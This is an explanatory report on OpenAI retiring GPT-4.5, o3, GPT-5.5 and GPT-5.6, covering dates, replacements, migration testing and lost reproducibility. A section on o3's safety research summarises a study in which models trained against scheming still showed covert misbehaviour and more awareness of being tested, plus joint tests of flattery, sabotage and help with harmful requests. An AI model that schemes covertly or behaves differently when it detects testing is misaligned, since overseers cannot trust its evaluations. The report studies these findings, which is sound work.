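| April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 |
| 5 May | GPT-5.5 Instant becomes the default model |
| 28 May | OpenAI updates GPT-5.5 Instant and announces the end of GPT-4.5 and o3 |
| 12 June | GPT-5.2 leaves |
| 24 June | OpenAI updates GPT-5.5 Instant again |
| 26 June | GPT-4.5 leaves |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol starts to reach paid plans |
| 6 August | OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and announces GPT-5.6 Luna as the default for Free and Go |
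| 26 August | o3 is due to leave |
| 14 October | GPT-5.5 leaves |

### 26 or 27 June

OpenAI's pages give different dates for GPT-4.5's removal from ChatGPT. As of late August, the model release notes still listed 27 June. The ChatGPT release notes list 26 June, both in the current version of the May notice and in a separate entry from that day.

The earlier date, 26 June, has better support, because OpenAI's entry from that day said the model was already unavailable. The later date, 27 June, is exactly 30 days after 28 May. OpenAI may have removed GPT-4.5 on the evening of 26 June in California, when it was already 27 June in Europe, but that is a guess. The difference would have mattered only to people who had waited until the final day to use the model one last time.

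OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) contain no exception for businesses or universities. On 26 June those customers got a simpler model picker and new plugin controls, but that day's notes don't mention GPT-4.5.

### What is known about 26 August

OpenAI's ChatGPT release notes have entries for 25 and 27 August but none for the 26th. The direct report that o3 left on 26 August comes from Park's article, which warrants some caution. Its publisher, Forkast, credits it to a "Forkast mind", which suggests that software wrote it. The article also contains mistakes. Park calls o3 the first major reasoning model to leave the consumer product, although o1 had left in April 2025 and o4-mini in February 2026. Park also credits o3 with 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, which was the score of the December 2024 preview.

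There is no proof, but OpenAI probably removed o3 on 26 August as planned, since it had given three months' notice. A few days before, it still listed that date in its model release notes. By November, OpenAI no longer listed o3 on its help page about legacy models for Enterprise and Edu, though it had taken every other model's name off the page too.

OpenAI announced no exception for o3 in business or university workspaces. The status of o3-pro is less clear. OpenAI did not name it in the May notice, and Park reports that it remained available to Pro, Team, Enterprise and Edu customers after OpenAI removed o3.

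OpenAI's help pages were an unreliable guide to which models were available that summer. Around the start of July, OpenAI listed o3 and o3 Pro as legacy models that an administrator could switch on. The same list included GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, even though OpenAI noted at the top of the page that it had retired them in February. In the November version, OpenAI told administrators to rely on their workspace settings and the model picker instead, which is probably the only way to confirm which models a particular workspace has.

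### What GPT-5.5 was

The Next Web described GPT-5.5 as OpenAI's first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5. A base model is the product of pretraining, so by that account the GPT-5 models in between were built on older pretraining.

According to 新智元's *永别了，GPT-5.5* ("Farewell, GPT-5.5", 2026), OpenAI presented the model as one that could finish hard work quickly, with few tokens and without step-by-step supervision. OpenAI did not market it mainly as a writer or a companion, so its selling points were closer to the reasons people had chosen o3.

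ChatGPT offered three versions, which OpenAI describes for Enterprise and Edu as Instant for immediate answers, Thinking for more thorough ones, and Pro for research. An Auto setting switched between Instant and Thinking. Instant could take in 128,000 tokens at once, the same as GPT-4.5 in the API, and Thinking could take in 196,000.

GPT-5.5 Instant replaced GPT-5.3 Instant as the default for all users on 5 May. OpenAI described it as more accurate and concise, better with images, science and maths, and better at deciding when to search the web. OpenAI also said it would ask fewer needless follow-up questions and use fewer emojis.

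OpenAI gave no test scores in that release note and compared the new model only with GPT-5.3 Instant, so GPT-4.5 and o3 users can't tell from it how the replacement would perform on their work. The retired models had different strengths, and a model that improves on GPT-5.3 Instant may not improve on either of them.

### A replacement that kept changing

OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May and again on 24 June, two days before it removed GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT. The June update concerned conversations in which people asked for advice, planned something or made a decision. OpenAI said the model would be better at finding the goal behind a question and remembering what the user had said earlier, and that it should adapt instead of repeating itself if the user disagreed with an answer. OpenAI also promised "greater creativity alongside better restraint".

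GPT-4.5's admirers had praised it for much the same things. The timing may be a coincidence, but the GPT-5.5 Instant available to people who lost GPT-4.5 was the third version in seven weeks. Anyone who had tried GPT-5.5 Instant in early May and gone back to GPT-4.5 had judged a somewhat different model.

On 8 June OpenAI also extended writing blocks, which were replacing canvas, to essays, reports and other long documents, and added a full-screen editor. A novelist moving from GPT-4.5 therefore got a new editor as well as a new model, which makes it harder to tell which one made the work better or worse.

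For o3 users, the closest equivalent was GPT-5.5 Thinking. On 10 June OpenAI renamed its thinking levels for Plus and Pro subscribers:

| Old name | New name | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Light | Removed | None |
| Thinking Standard | Medium | Plus and Pro |
| Thinking Extended | High | Plus and Pro |
| Thinking Heavy | Extra High | Pro only |

None of these levels reproduced o3. OpenAI had explained in February that thinking times are not directly comparable across models because it tunes each model separately. Subscribers could choose how long GPT-5.5 thought, but they had to try the levels to find which one suited the work they had done with o3.

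### GPT-5.6 arrived before o3 left

On 9 July OpenAI began offering GPT-5.6 Sol on paid ChatGPT plans as its main reasoning model for complex work, including research, science and coding. It replaced GPT-5.5 as the newest model 48 days before o3 was due to leave ChatGPT.

A month later, OpenAI revised GPT-5.6 Sol for Plus and Pro users. It promised more reliable facts and more focused answers in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), and added a slider for how much thought went into each response. GPT-5.6 Luna replaced GPT-5.5 for free users, according to Business Today's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.6 Luna as default ChatGPT model* (2026). GPT-5.5 Instant had been their default for about three months, compared with 451 days for GPT-4o.

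The longer notice period for o3 let its users wait until August and move directly to GPT-5.6 Sol. Those who moved their work to GPT-5.5 in June had to move it again by mid-October. GPT-4.5 users could not move directly to GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI removed their model 13 days before the new one arrived.

OpenAI didn't compare the August update to o3 when describing it, so that description doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol did o3's old jobs better. Sol's improved reliability would matter if it held up, since o3 had made more false statements than o1 on OpenAI's factual tests. But even if Sol was more reliable on average, some research routines may have worked less well after the switch from o3.

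### Why GPT-4.5 was the one people mourned

GPT-4.5 got most of the attention in May. Android Authority covered both removals but called only GPT-4.5 "beloved" in its headline, and AI Tool Briefing and it-daily also named GPT-4.5 in their headlines. This must be partly because OpenAI was removing it two months sooner than o3.

People had already made clear what they valued in GPT-4.5 when OpenAI removed it in 2025. Developers who lost it in the API wrote about how well it understood a request, and ChatGPT users who lost it that August missed its writing and companionship. Some people, including Ben Hylak of Raindrop.AI, valued both GPT-4.5 and o3.

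The complaints about o3 seem to have been different. Park describes posts on X that accused OpenAI of consumer fraud or blamed a shortage of computing power. Park also reports that users encountered bugs, changes in tone and different behaviour in complicated tasks with tools, but names none of these users and gives no numbers.

Posts on X are not representative of ChatGPT's users, because people who are content with a replacement have little reason to write about it. Wu's count of the #keep4o protest stops in March 2026, so it can't show which of the two later removals caused more anger.

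There are still good reasons to expect fewer complaints about o3's removal than about GPT-4.5's. People who used o3 for calculations or research could check whether a newer model got the right answer, but people who liked GPT-4.5's writing could not judge a replacement that way. Reasoning was also the area in which OpenAI's models had improved fastest. o3 users had three times as much notice as GPT-4.5 users, and they could still use the model through the API.

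### How to test whether GPT-4.5 wrote better

The usual way to test a claim about style is a blind comparison, in which people choose between two unlabelled answers to the same prompt. Sites such as Chatbot Arena turn many of these votes into ratings. On the common Elo scale, which comes from chess, a model that leads another by d points should win this share of the votes:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

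At launch, OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 56.8% of creative queries and 63.2% of professional ones. The formula gives leads of about 48 and 94 points:

| Share of votes won | Lead in points |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 56.8% | 48 |
| 63.2% | 94 |
| 75% | 191 |

Detecting a small preference takes many votes. With 100 independent comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so a result of 56.8% could easily be chance. Distinguishing that result from 50% with the usual 95% confidence takes roughly 210 comparisons. A handful of examples posted side by side is too few, even if they were chosen fairly.

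Even with enough votes, the comparison has limits. Voters may favor long or neatly formatted answers, especially if they read quickly. They usually judge a single reply, while many of GPT-4.5's admirers valued what happened over a long conversation. The result also reflects average taste. If 56.8% of votes went to GPT-4.5, the other 43.2% went to GPT-4o, and a particular writer can't tell from either figure which model suits their work.

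It is also risky to infer the result of one comparison from others. Suppose three readers rank three models like this:

| Reader | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.3 | GPT-4.5 |
| Ben | GPT-5.3 | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5.5 |
| Carla | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.3 |

Of the three invented readers, two prefer GPT-5.3 to GPT-4.5 and two prefer GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.3, but two also prefer GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.5. The example shows why OpenAI could improve on the previous model each time and still end up with one that many people liked less than GPT-4.5. Only a direct comparison between GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.5 would rule that out.

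Creative-writing benchmarks often replace human readers with a language model. The judge scores each story against a list of criteria, such as plot, character and originality, or chooses the better of two stories. This is cheap and easy to repeat. But the judge can favour longer texts, whichever text comes first, or prose that resembles its own. Testers can remove some of this bias by limiting the length and swapping the order. It is harder to find out whether human readers would agree with the judge's scores and choices without asking some of them. Scores can also bunch near the top of the scale, as they did in Keeman and Keeman's test of empathy.

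### What the evidence supports

The timing of the removals made GPT-4.5 hard to compare with GPT-5.5. Automated benchmarks normally run through the API, and OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from it nine months before releasing GPT-5.5. A benchmark that includes both has to use GPT-4.5 answers or scores from before July 2025. From April to June 2026, paying users with access to GPT-4.5 could still give both models the same prompt in ChatGPT, but only by hand.

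o3 is easier. Until 11 December, a developer can send identical prompts to o3 and GPT-5.5 through the API and compare the answers.

GPT-4.5's admirers have some support from OpenAI for their view that ordinary tests missed what they liked about the model. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it wrote that tone, relevance and conversational flow were "nuanced problems that don't always show up in benchmarks". Developers had made a similar argument a year earlier, when OpenAI used benchmark results to justify replacing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4.1.

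The evidence doesn't show that GPT-4.5 generally wrote better than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's launch figures show a modest preference for GPT-4.5 over GPT-4o, a much older model than GPT-5.5. In its notes on GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI promises more natural and creative answers but doesn't compare the model with GPT-4.5 on either quality. Users' affection for GPT-4.5 is evidence that it suited some people, and it may have suited them better than any model since.

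Old conversations stay in the account, so a writer can still run a small test. They could give a current model the prompts from several GPT-4.5 chats, remove the labels from both sets of answers and ask somebody else to choose the better one for each prompt. The result would apply only to that writer's work, but that is what most of these users wanted to know about.

### GPT-5.5's own removal

GPT-5.5 lasted less than six months. On 4 October, 新智元 reported OpenAI's announcement that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on all plans on 14 October. OpenAI would also remove it from Codex, its coding agent, and ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer tasks. It recommended GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra as replacements. Releasebot lists the removal as taking place on 14 October.

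新智元 complained that there was no transition period and no legacy option. If OpenAI made the announcement only shortly before the article appeared, users had less than two weeks' notice, compared with 15 days for GPT-4o users. But they had been able to try the successor for much longer. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.2 in June, it wrote that models would "generally remain available in ChatGPT for 90 days after a successor is released". It removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT 97 days after GPT-5.6 Sol began to roll out. A subscriber who knew this guideline could have guessed the date to within about a week, but it appeared in a release note about a different model.

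新智元 also argued that forcing users onto newer models costs them money, because those models use more tokens for thinking. This is most plausible for people who pay by usage. Subscribers who only chat pay the same monthly fee whichever model they use, though a model that needs more computing power could come with tighter limits.

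## The end of o3 in the API and what researchers lose, June to December 2026

On 11 June 2026 OpenAI notified developers that it would shut down o3 and o3-pro in the API on 11 December. Two weeks earlier, it had told ChatGPT users in a notice that nothing would change in the API. That was accurate at the time, but it did not guarantee that o3 would stay available there.

Developers had another reason to think o3 would stay in the API. In April OpenAI had announced that it would retire many older API models, including o1, o3-mini and o4-mini. A developer who went through the list in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* concluded that "the only thing spared is o3". The June notice included o3, along with four versions of GPT-5.

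The exact day is slightly uncertain. In another thread, *Clarification needed*, a developer reported that OpenAI's notice gave 10 December for the GPT-5 models, while its public list gives 11 December. The earlier date is the safer one to plan for if still using o3.

### A recommended replacement that changed twice

OpenAI changed its suggested replacement for o3 as newer models came out. The June entries below come from the consultancy Private DevOps, and the later ones come from OpenAI's list.

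| Time in 2026 | Replacement for o3 | Replacement for o3-pro |
|---|---|---|
| June | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Early August | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol in pro mode |
| November | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol in pro mode |

As of November, OpenAI had removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT but had not announced an end date for it in the API. A developer who moved to GPT-5.5 in June will probably have to move again sooner than one who waited. o3 will have lasted about 20 months in the API and GPT-5 about 16. If GPT-5.5 lasts 16 to 20 months, OpenAI will remove it from the API between August and December 2027.

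API users who followed OpenAI's advice on replacements have had to switch models again before. OpenAI recommended o3 as the replacement for o1-preview, which it shut down in July 2025. It recommended GPT-4.1 to developers who were losing GPT-4.5 that same month. OpenAI now plans to remove GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o from the API on 14 January 2027, and it recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for both.

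Developers don't have to use the model OpenAI recommends, and it may not suit their budget. The developer in *Clarification needed* used GPT-5 mini to sort large volumes of text cheaply, and worried that GPT-5.4 mini, the model OpenAI first suggested, cost more.

### How to move a program off o3

OpenAI advises developers to run representative requests on both models and compare the answers, the delay and the cost before switching. In practice that means roughly the following:

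1. Find every place that names o3. Private DevOps points out that a model's name is often scattered across code, settings, scheduled jobs and old notebooks, and each copy will fail on the same day.
2. Collect a few hundred real requests, including difficult ones, and save o3's answers to them.
3. Send the same requests to the new model and compare the results.
4. Switch over behind a setting that can be reversed, and keep o3 as a fallback while it still runs.

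OpenAI's November list of names it will shut down includes plain "o3", so programs that use this short name instead of a dated snapshot will probably fail too. This contradicts Private DevOps, which wrote that such programs would keep working because OpenAI would point the short name to a newer model.

To see how the comparison works, suppose a developer tests 200 requests that have clear right answers:

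| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| o3 right | 170 | 6 |
| o3 wrong | 14 | 10 |

The new model gets 184 requests right (92%) and o3 gets 176 (88%). The whole difference comes from the 20 requests that only one model got right, 14 by the new model and 6 by o3. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 12% of the time, so the developer can't be confident that the new model is better. The six requests that only o3 got right are worth checking by hand, because those are the errors customers would notice.

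The cost per request also needs measuring, because a model with a higher price per token can cost less if it uses fewer tokens. With 20,000 tokens of hidden thinking, the earlier example request costs about 19 cents on o3. A hypothetical replacement that charged twice as much per token but needed only 8,000 tokens of thinking would cost about 18 cents. The slowest response times matter as much as the average, especially if a person is waiting.

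OpenAI made this testing slightly harder by closing its Evals platform, where developers could store and run such tests. The platform became read-only on 31 October and was due to shut down on 30 November, 11 days before o3. OpenAI directed users to another tool, Promptfoo.

A test set remains useful if the recommended model changes again, because the developer can run the same requests on each new candidate and compare its answers with o3's. This only works if the developer saves o3's answers before the shutdown.

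Some customers may be able to keep o3 longer by paying OpenAI for dedicated capacity, though OpenAI doesn't promise this for any particular model. Microsoft's Azure cloud has separate retirement dates for OpenAI's models, which are not necessarily later. Microsoft has listed 14 October 2026 for GPT-4.1, three months before OpenAI's own date.

### Why a shutdown stops others from rerunning an experiment

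Researchers who want to check a published result about o3 need o3 itself, even if another model could do the same job for a business.

Computer scientists often distinguish between reproducing a study, which means getting the same result with the original materials, and replicating it, which means getting the same result with independently made materials. For most computational research, the original materials are code and data that researchers can publish. When a study uses a closed model, the most important material stays on the developer's computers. Once the developer stops running the model, the published code can no longer get responses from it.

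Other researchers can still try the experiment on a newer model, but if they get a different result, they can't tell whether the first study was wrong or the two models behave differently.

A similar problem arises when a paper doesn't specify which model version it used, even if the model still runs. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) repeated part of an experiment in which GPT-4 translated programs between programming languages. The original paper reported success on 79.9% of translations from Python. In 15 new runs, the average success rate never rose above 56%. The original paper did not specify the version of GPT-4, so the cause may be a different version, a difference in set-up or an error. The replication used a June 2023 snapshot that OpenAI scheduled for shutdown in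 October 2026, so researchers can no longer expect to settle the question through the ordinary API.

### What researchers learned about o3's safety

o3 was the subject of several studies of AI safety. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published an experiment on scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that a model's developers or users would not accept. They trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to avoid it. In their tests the training made covert misbehaviour much rarer but did not eliminate it. The trained models also showed more signs of recognising that they were being tested, so part of the improvement might not carry over to real use.

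Outsiders could run the tests on the ordinary o3, which served as the comparison, but they could never repeat the whole experiment because OpenAI did not release the specially trained versions. After the shutdown they will have only the published results and the excerpts from the models' reasoning. They can still dispute how the researchers interpreted an excerpt, but if someone invents a better way to detect whether a model knows it is being tested, they won't be able to try it on o3.

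In a second example, from the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in simulated situations involving misuse, flattery and sabotage. o3 behaved most robustly of the OpenAI models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with harmful requests, such as instructions for making drugs. The companies had relaxed some safety filters for each other, according to ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests*, so other researchers could repeat the tests only approximately. If OpenAI keeps to its schedule, all four models will have left its API by mid-January 2027.

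### What METR could check because o3 was still available

METR's time horizon is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In April 2025, *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* put o3's time horizon at about an hour and a half. By January 2026, METR had added tasks to its test, corrected or removed faulty ones, and switched to different software for running them. It then retested o3, as *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes.

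Because o3 was still available, METR could run it on both sets of tasks with both kinds of software and see what each change did:

| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Old set of 170 tasks | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| New set of 228 tasks | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

The new tasks raised the estimate with both the old and the new software, while the new software lowered it only on the old tasks. METR's updated figure for o3 was 121 minutes, with a plausible range of 74 to 201, so the original estimate had been reasonable but probably a little low. Researchers cannot make this kind of correction after a model is shut down.

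METR updated only 14 of its 33 earlier estimates. It left out some models because they were too weak to affect the trend or needed different supporting software, and others because they were no longer available to the public. For its long-term trend, METR had to combine new estimates for recent models with old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. If METR changes its tasks again after December, it probably won't be able to update its estimate for o3 unless OpenAI gives it special access.

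Researchers will still be able to check much of METR's work on o3. METR publishes its code and raw data, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each model typically attempts each task eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails, giving about 1,800 results per model on the new task set. Anyone can recalculate the estimate without a task they distrust, or with a different statistical method. METR tried different methods itself in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). It also thought that a mismatch between a task's difficulty for a model and the time it took a person was fairly unlikely to move the estimates outside their published ranges.

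### How much research depends on models that disappear

o3 is a small part of a larger problem. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers on language processing published since 2018. They used a language model to find which models each paper had used, and a manual check of 100 papers found it about 95% accurate. Of these papers, 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and OpenAI's models appeared in 95% of that group.

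By late June 2026, 71.6% of the papers that used these closed models had used at least one that its developer had since deprecated, and 34.3% had used at least one that had been shut down. For 1,348 papers, every closed model they used had been shut down. The 34.3% figure is almost certainly higher now, because OpenAI scheduled GPT-4 for shutdown on 23 October and 6,513 of the papers had used it.

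A paper counts toward these figures if it used one retired model among several, perhaps only for comparison, so the figures don't mean that a third of the papers are wrong or that their main results can no longer be checked. The researchers also had to work with vague descriptions, since only 14% of the mentions of closed models included an exact snapshot.

In medicine, models are often retired soon after the papers that mention them are published. For *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) collected 8,931 mentions of specific models in the summaries of biomedical papers. In 42% of them, the model had been retired before publication or was due to be retired within two years of it. The median time from publication to retirement was about a year and a half (538 days). Of the 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5,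 a third came out after Anthropic had retired it, since peer review can take up much of the time a model is available.

The 42% figure is already out of date. Wolfrath and colleagues counted GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as having no retirement date, but OpenAI has since set one in January 2027. Any paper that used either model and came out after mid-January 2025 now falls within the two-year limit. If every paper that used them did, the share would be 58%, so the true figure is between 42% and 58%.

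Keeping models available would not solve everything. Angermeir and colleagues started with 85 software-engineering papers from 2024 and found 18 that used OpenAI's models and seemed to provide what was needed for a rerun. They got only five to run. They could reproduce two of these partly and none completely. Retired models caused trouble in five of the 18, but missing files affected six, and so did unspecified versions of other software. (Dong and colleagues cite this study as if all 85 papers had failed a rerun, which overstates the result.)

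Models can also become unavailable sooner than OpenAI's six-month rule would suggest, which is a particular problem for studies that use many of them. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that when the researchers checked their own work on 17 August, about ten weeks after they finished collecting data, ten of their 15 models were gone. They had earlier reported that models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu, were inaccessible. They now suspected that their own software had timed out before the models finished reasoning, but they couldn't confirm this because the models that had failed were among those no longer available.

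### Saving the answers

The easiest remedy is for researchers to publish everything the model wrote. Dong and colleagues want them to do this or repeat the work on a model with public weights, or at least to acknowledge that an exact rerun will become impossible. Storage is hardly an obstacle, since a million answers of 1,000 tokens each take up about four gigabytes.

Other researchers can use saved answers to check the scoring and look for patterns the authors missed. They can't use them to find out what the model would have done with a different prompt, which is often what a sceptic wants to know. Saved o3 answers also leave out most of what the model wrote, because OpenAI doesn't give customers the full chain of thought.

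Publishing everything carries risks too. Answers from a test of dangerous knowledge may contain that knowledge, and answers about patients may contain private information. Developers may also train later models on published test questions, deliberately or not, which would make the test less useful. Researchers could deposit sensitive records in a restricted archive, but somebody would have to fund it and decide who gets access.

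### Keeping a model for researchers

OpenAI could also keep old models running for approved researchers after ordinary customers lose them. In March 2023 it gave three days' notice that it would shut down its early coding models. But its list of model shutdowns includes one of them, code-davinci-002, again with a date in January 2024, which suggests that OpenAI let some people keep using it for longer.

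Keeping an old model available is expensive because it occupies costly chips even when idle, but researchers don't need it every day. At the $40 an hour used earlier for a server with eight chips, a full year costs about $350,000 and two separate weeks cost about $13,400. o3 may need more than one such server, and staff would have to keep the old software working. Even so, opening a retired model for a week or two each year, on dates announced in advance, would be far cheaper than offering it continuously.

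Security is a harder problem because a stolen account could do more damage. An old model may lack the protections of newer ones, and safety researchers often want the filters off. OpenAI would have to check applicants and monitor their use. It would also be choosing who could investigate its own products, which is awkward if a study might embarrass it. An outside body could choose the researchers instead, with OpenAI able to refuse only on security grounds.

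### Releasing the weights

Publishing a model's weights would preserve access most fully, since researchers could run the same model for as long as they had suitable hardware. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend using models with public weights for work that must remain repeatable for years, and archiving a copy of the weights alongside the paper.

However, running a large model is expensive, and releasing o3's weights would shift that cost from OpenAI to researchers. Dong and colleagues found that papers using open models with more than 70 billion weights came from a much narrower group of institutions than papers using small ones. A university without enough chips would gain little directly from the weights, though it could rent computing power or work with a better-equipped laboratory.

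The security objection to releasing the weights is that it can't be undone. People can train a downloaded model to ignore its safeguards, and the developer can't monitor its use or fix flaws found later. Releasing o3 would probably add less danger now than in 2025, since dozens of models outrank it and some of the newer ones have public weights. OpenAI would still have commercial reasons to refuse, because anyone with the weights could read o3's full chains of thought and use them to train a competing model.

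Researchers can avoid depending on that decision by running each new experiment on an open model as well as a closed one. This roughly doubles the testing, and a result from the open model may not hold for the closed one. But later researchers will be able to repeat the work exactly on at least one model.

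## The rule of November 2026 and how other developers retire models

On 23 November 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would leave ChatGPT on 23 December. It also said that, as a general rule, it will usually retire models two generations old as new ones come out, to free computing capacity and let more people use the stronger models. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported both in *OpenAI宣布GPT-6.2 Sol登陆ChatGPT，GPT-5.6系列将于12月23日退役* (2026).

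In May, OpenAI said it was removing GPT-4.5 and o3 because of their "limited usage". The November rule is based on a model's age, so OpenAI has to retire popular models too. OpenAI gave computing capacity as its reason for the rule. It-daily and Thurrott had guessed in May that capacity was also the reason for removing GPT-4.5 and o3, which is now more plausible but still unconfirmed.

### What leaves on 23 December

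GPT-5.6 has three versions. Sol is the most powerful, Luna is built for speed, and Terra is a compromise for everyday work, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). OpenAI will remove Sol from ordinary chats, ChatGPT Work and Codex, and will remove Terra from Work and Codex on the same day. Neither IT之家 nor Banasiak's *ChatGPT dostaje nowy model. Dwa starsze idą w odstawkę* (2026) mentions Luna or the API.

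The replacement in chat is GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI began giving to Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers on the day of the announcement. OpenAI says it is better at following detailed instructions, reading small print in photos and comparing products online. Banasiak gives these results from OpenAI's own tests:

| Test | GPT-6.2 | GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding images | 71.7% | 47.4% |
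| Following complicated instructions | 78.1% | 62.5% |
| BrowseComp, a test of web research | 64.5% | 54.4% |

The gains are large, but they are measured against GPT-6, so people who had stayed on GPT-5.6 can't tell from them what they will gain or lose.

Some users were unhappy anyway. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, quoted users calling the change "painful" and reported that fans thought GPT-6.2 was worse. Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026) also described protests on X. Blake's article appeared the day after GPT-6.2 Sol became available in ordinary chats, so these users had barely tried it there, though some may have used it in Work or Codex the week before. Their reaction is better evidence of attachment to GPT-5.6 than of faults in GPT-6.2 Sol.

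API prices give some support to OpenAI's reason. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) listed the model at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Sol cost half as much, according to *ChatGPT's new GPT-6 Sol and Luna models are faster, better* (Gangwar, 2026), and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists that model at $2 for input and $10 for output. If prices roughly follow running costs, moving people off GPT-5.6 frees chips even if they ask as many questions. But prices also reflect competition and profit margins, so they are only a rough guide to running costs.

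For somebody who pays by the token, GPT-6.1 Sol would have to write three times as many output tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol before its output cost more. This weakens 新智元's complaint that forced moves cost users money because newer models think for longer. The complaint was fairer in October, when OpenAI suggested GPT-6 Astra to people losing GPT-5.5. Astra costs $10 and $50, well above GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What counts as a generation

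OpenAI has defined the word. When it introduced the names Sol, Terra and Luna, it explained that "the number identifies a model's generation", as quoted in 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrading ChatGPT and Codex with new GPT-5.6 models in limited release*. The names stand for levels of capability that can improve at their own pace. By that definition GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 are three generations, but they did not all reach the same products:

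| Generation | Ordinary chats | Work and Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | July |
| GPT-6 | October | September |
| GPT-6.1 | Not at launch | September |
| GPT-6.2 | November | November |

GPT-5.6 is therefore two generations behind in ordinary chats and three in Work and Codex. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget* (Schenck, 2026) reported that chat users would have to wait for GPT-6.1.

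Treating GPT-6.1 as a minor update would remove the mismatch only if GPT-6.2 counted as a new generation. OpenAI did call GPT-6.1 "an upgrade to GPT‑6 Sol", but GPT-6.2 might be a minor update too, which would put GPT-5.6 only one generation back. Counting generations separately for each named version doesn't remove the mismatch either. OpenAI is also retiring GPT-5.6 Terra, although GPT-6.1 Terra, released on 26 October, seems to be the only newer Terra.

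The explanation that fits best is that OpenAI counts the numbered releases in ordinary chats, then removes the old model from all of ChatGPT at once. This is consistent with the removal of GPT-5.5, which was followed by GPT-5.6 and then GPT-6. OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 on 14 October, about a week after GPT-6 began reaching all ChatGPT plans (Moon, 2026, *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT*). Only two cases support this explanation, and OpenAI could settle the question by stating its rule.

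The notice period is also uncertain. GPT-5.6 users got 30 days. OpenAI had announced GPT-5.5's 14 October removal by 16 September, when IT之家 published *OpenAI GPT-5.5模型10月14日下线* (2026), so GPT-5.5 users got about four weeks, and 新智元 was wrong to claim that there was no transition period. These similar periods may mean that a month is now normal, but OpenAI has not promised one.

It is also unclear what happened to the June 2026 guideline that models generally stay in ChatGPT for 90 days after a successor arrives. 23 December is three months after GPT-6 Sol appeared in Work and Codex, but only about 11 weeks after GPT-6 reached most chat users.

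Even with a fixed notice period, nobody outside OpenAI could work out a removal date far in advance, because it depends on when new models arrive. If OpenAI gives notice as soon as the second newer generation is out, a model lasts for

time to the first successor + time to the second + notice period.

For GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary chats, that is about 90 + 47 + 30 = 167 days. If OpenAI released a new generation every 47 days, the total would fall to 124 days, or about four months. The rule makes removals easier to predict, as Nick Turley promised after the GPT-4o protest, but faster progress would give users less time with each model.

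### What the rule would have done to GPT-4.5 and o3

Under the rule of November 2026, OpenAI would have retired both models much sooner. GPT-4.5 was two generations behind when GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025. With a month's notice, it would have left ChatGPT that December, six months before it did. By June 2026, OpenAI had released six newer generations, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

o3 has no place in the same sequence of numbers. The nearest thing to a successor was GPT-5 Thinking, to which OpenAI moved old o3 chats in August 2025. Counting from there, o3 would also have left in December 2025, eight months early.

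| Model | Time in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 485 days |
| o3 | 497 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 167 days |

(The figures run from first release to the removal date OpenAI announced, and ignore the days in August 2025 when most subscribers lost the two older models.)

Until the middle of 2026, OpenAI did not retire models in order of age. It removed GPT-5 in February and GPT-5.1 in March, while the older GPT-4.5 and o3 stayed. One possible reason is that GPT-5.1 had obvious successors that did the same things better, whereas GPT-4.5 had a style that some people could not find elsewhere. A rule based on age does not account for that difference. OpenAI says it will usually follow the rule, but it hasn't given any grounds for an exception.

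The case for the rule is that it is simple and treats everyone alike. OpenAI doesn't have to argue over each model's merits, and subscribers know that any model they like is temporary. That should discourage people from building something important around one model in ChatGPT, but the rule offers nothing to those who do it anyway once the model's retirement date has passed.

### Anthropic's promise to keep the weights

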